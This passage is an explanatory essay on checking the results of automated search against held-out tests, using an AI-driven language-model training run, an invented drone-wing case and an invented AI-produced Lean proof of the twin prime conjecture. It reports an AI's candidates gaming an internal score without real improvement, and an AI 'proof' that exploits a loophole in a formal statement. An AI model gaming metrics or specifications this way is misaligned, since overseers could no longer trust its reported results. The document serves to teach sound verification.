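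*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an AI system that spent weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter language model without human help. In the model's weakest area of reasoning, new candidates got record scores on the system's internal measure without improving on an external one. The system detected the mismatch and began looking for changes that lowered the internal score while raising the external one. This was a sensible repair, but anyone judging the final model would need another test because the external score was now guiding the search.

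### A simulated wing design

This case and the next are invented. A company wants a better wing for its delivery drones. Its search tries 40,000 shapes in a flow simulator, and the best one has 18% less drag than the current wing at the same lift. The chief engineer has to decide whether to pay for new moulds.

She first writes down the claim that matters, which is that the new wing will cut drag by at least 8% on drones in service. The search measured only the drag of a perfectly smooth, rigid wing in one simulator. She reserves a second simulator and a wind tunnel, and gives the search team no access to either.

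The cheapest check is a physical limit. A flat wing cannot produce lift without some drag, and the drag coefficient due to lift is at least

C_L² / (πA),

where C_L is the lift coefficient, a measure of lift adjusted for the wing's size and speed, and A is the wingspan divided by the wing's average width. With C_L = 0.6 and A = 8, the limit is about 0.0143. The winner's total drag coefficient is 0.0246, which leaves a plausible amount for friction, so the design passes.

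Next she re-simulates the winning design on finer grids. The simulator divides the air into cells, and halving their width twice lowers the saving from 18% to 11.3% and then 9.6%. The second drop is about a quarter of the first, so the saving is converging to about 9%, and the coarse grid accounted for about half of the original gain.

The team repeats the search on the finest grid, and the new winner saves 14%. An even finer grid barely changes that figure, but passing this test is now weaker evidence because the team has adapted the search to it. The reserved simulator shows a saving of 12%. The engineer had decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to three percentage points, so the two simulators agree closely enough.

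Both simulators model the wing as smooth and rigid, so their agreement doesn't show how dirt or bending would affect the design. She asks an outside specialist what the simulators leave out. He points out that the design relies on smooth airflow over the front half of the wing, which dead insects could disrupt.

She therefore has the tunnel staff test the new wing, the present one and a design with a middling score, first clean and then with strips of grit near the front edge. To pass, the new wing must save at least 8% in both conditions. The staff calibrate the force balance with known weights. They also calculate the drag from the air pressure behind the wing, in case the mounting distorts the balance's readings. The new wing saves 12% when clean but only 3% with grit.

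The simulators' predictions for a clean wing were nearly right, but the claim about drones in service is false, and the company does not buy the moulds. If the team uses the tunnel results to design a wing that tolerates dirt, the tunnel becomes part of the search, so the final test should take place in flight, on wings dirtied by normal use.

### A machine-checked proof of an open conjecture

A company announces that its AI system has proved the twin prime conjecture, which is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. The company submits several thousand lines of Lean to a journal, whose editor must decide whether to believe the claim.

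She first asks how the company searched. The system worked on 500 open problems whose formal statements another model had written. Its developers trained it against Lean's official kernel and nanoda. If 1% of the formal statements are accidentally easy, the system can prove about five of them without solving the original problems. If it can also solve one problem properly, about one in six of its successes will be real.

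Reading the statement is cheap, so she starts there. In words, it is:

for every natural number N, there are different primes p and q, both greater than N, with (q − p)² ≤ 4.

In ordinary arithmetic, this is equivalent to the twin prime conjecture. But p and q are natural numbers here, so Lean evaluates q − p as zero whenever q is smaller than p. Any two primes above N therefore satisfy the statement if p is the larger one, and Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. Most of the submitted file is irrelevant. The conjecture is still open, but the proof is valid, so running more kernels would not have revealed the problem.

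The editor asks two number theorists to write a new statement. They choose "for every natural number N, there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime", which avoids subtraction. Three months later, the company submits a 60,000-line proof of it.

A Lean programmer runs Comparator, which takes an afternoon. The statement matches, the proof uses only the three standard axioms, and both the official kernel and nanoda accept it. Since the system trained against those two kernels, the programmer also runs two kernels that the company says it has never used and whose code does not come from the official kernel. One accepts the proof, but the other rejects a definition on line 41,000.

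Three acceptances are not enough to dismiss the rejection, so the programmer extracts the definition and investigates. The definition is legal, and the kernel that rejected it has a bug affecting a rare kind of type. The kernel's author fixes the bug, and the kernel then accepts the whole proof. The programmer also runs the fixed kernel on a collection of invalid proofs to check that it still rejects them.

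All four kernels could still share a flaw. One lemma in the proof states that a pair of twin primes lies between x and 2x for every x above 1,000, and a short program confirms this for every x up to a billion. A counterexample would have exposed a serious error, but finding none is only weak evidence that the proof is valid, since a lemma can be true even if its proof is invalid.

The check that takes the most work comes last. The number theorists spend six weeks working out the main argument from the Lean code and writing it in ordinary mathematics. They might overlook a gap in a routine lemma, which the kernels would catch. But they would get stuck on a step that worked only because of a kernel bug, since it would have no counterpart in ordinary mathematics. They manage to write out the whole argument, and the editor accepts the theorem.

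The company's announcement also gives a formula for the number of twin primes below any given number. The Lean files contain no such formula, so the editor asks the company to remove it from the paper or prove it.
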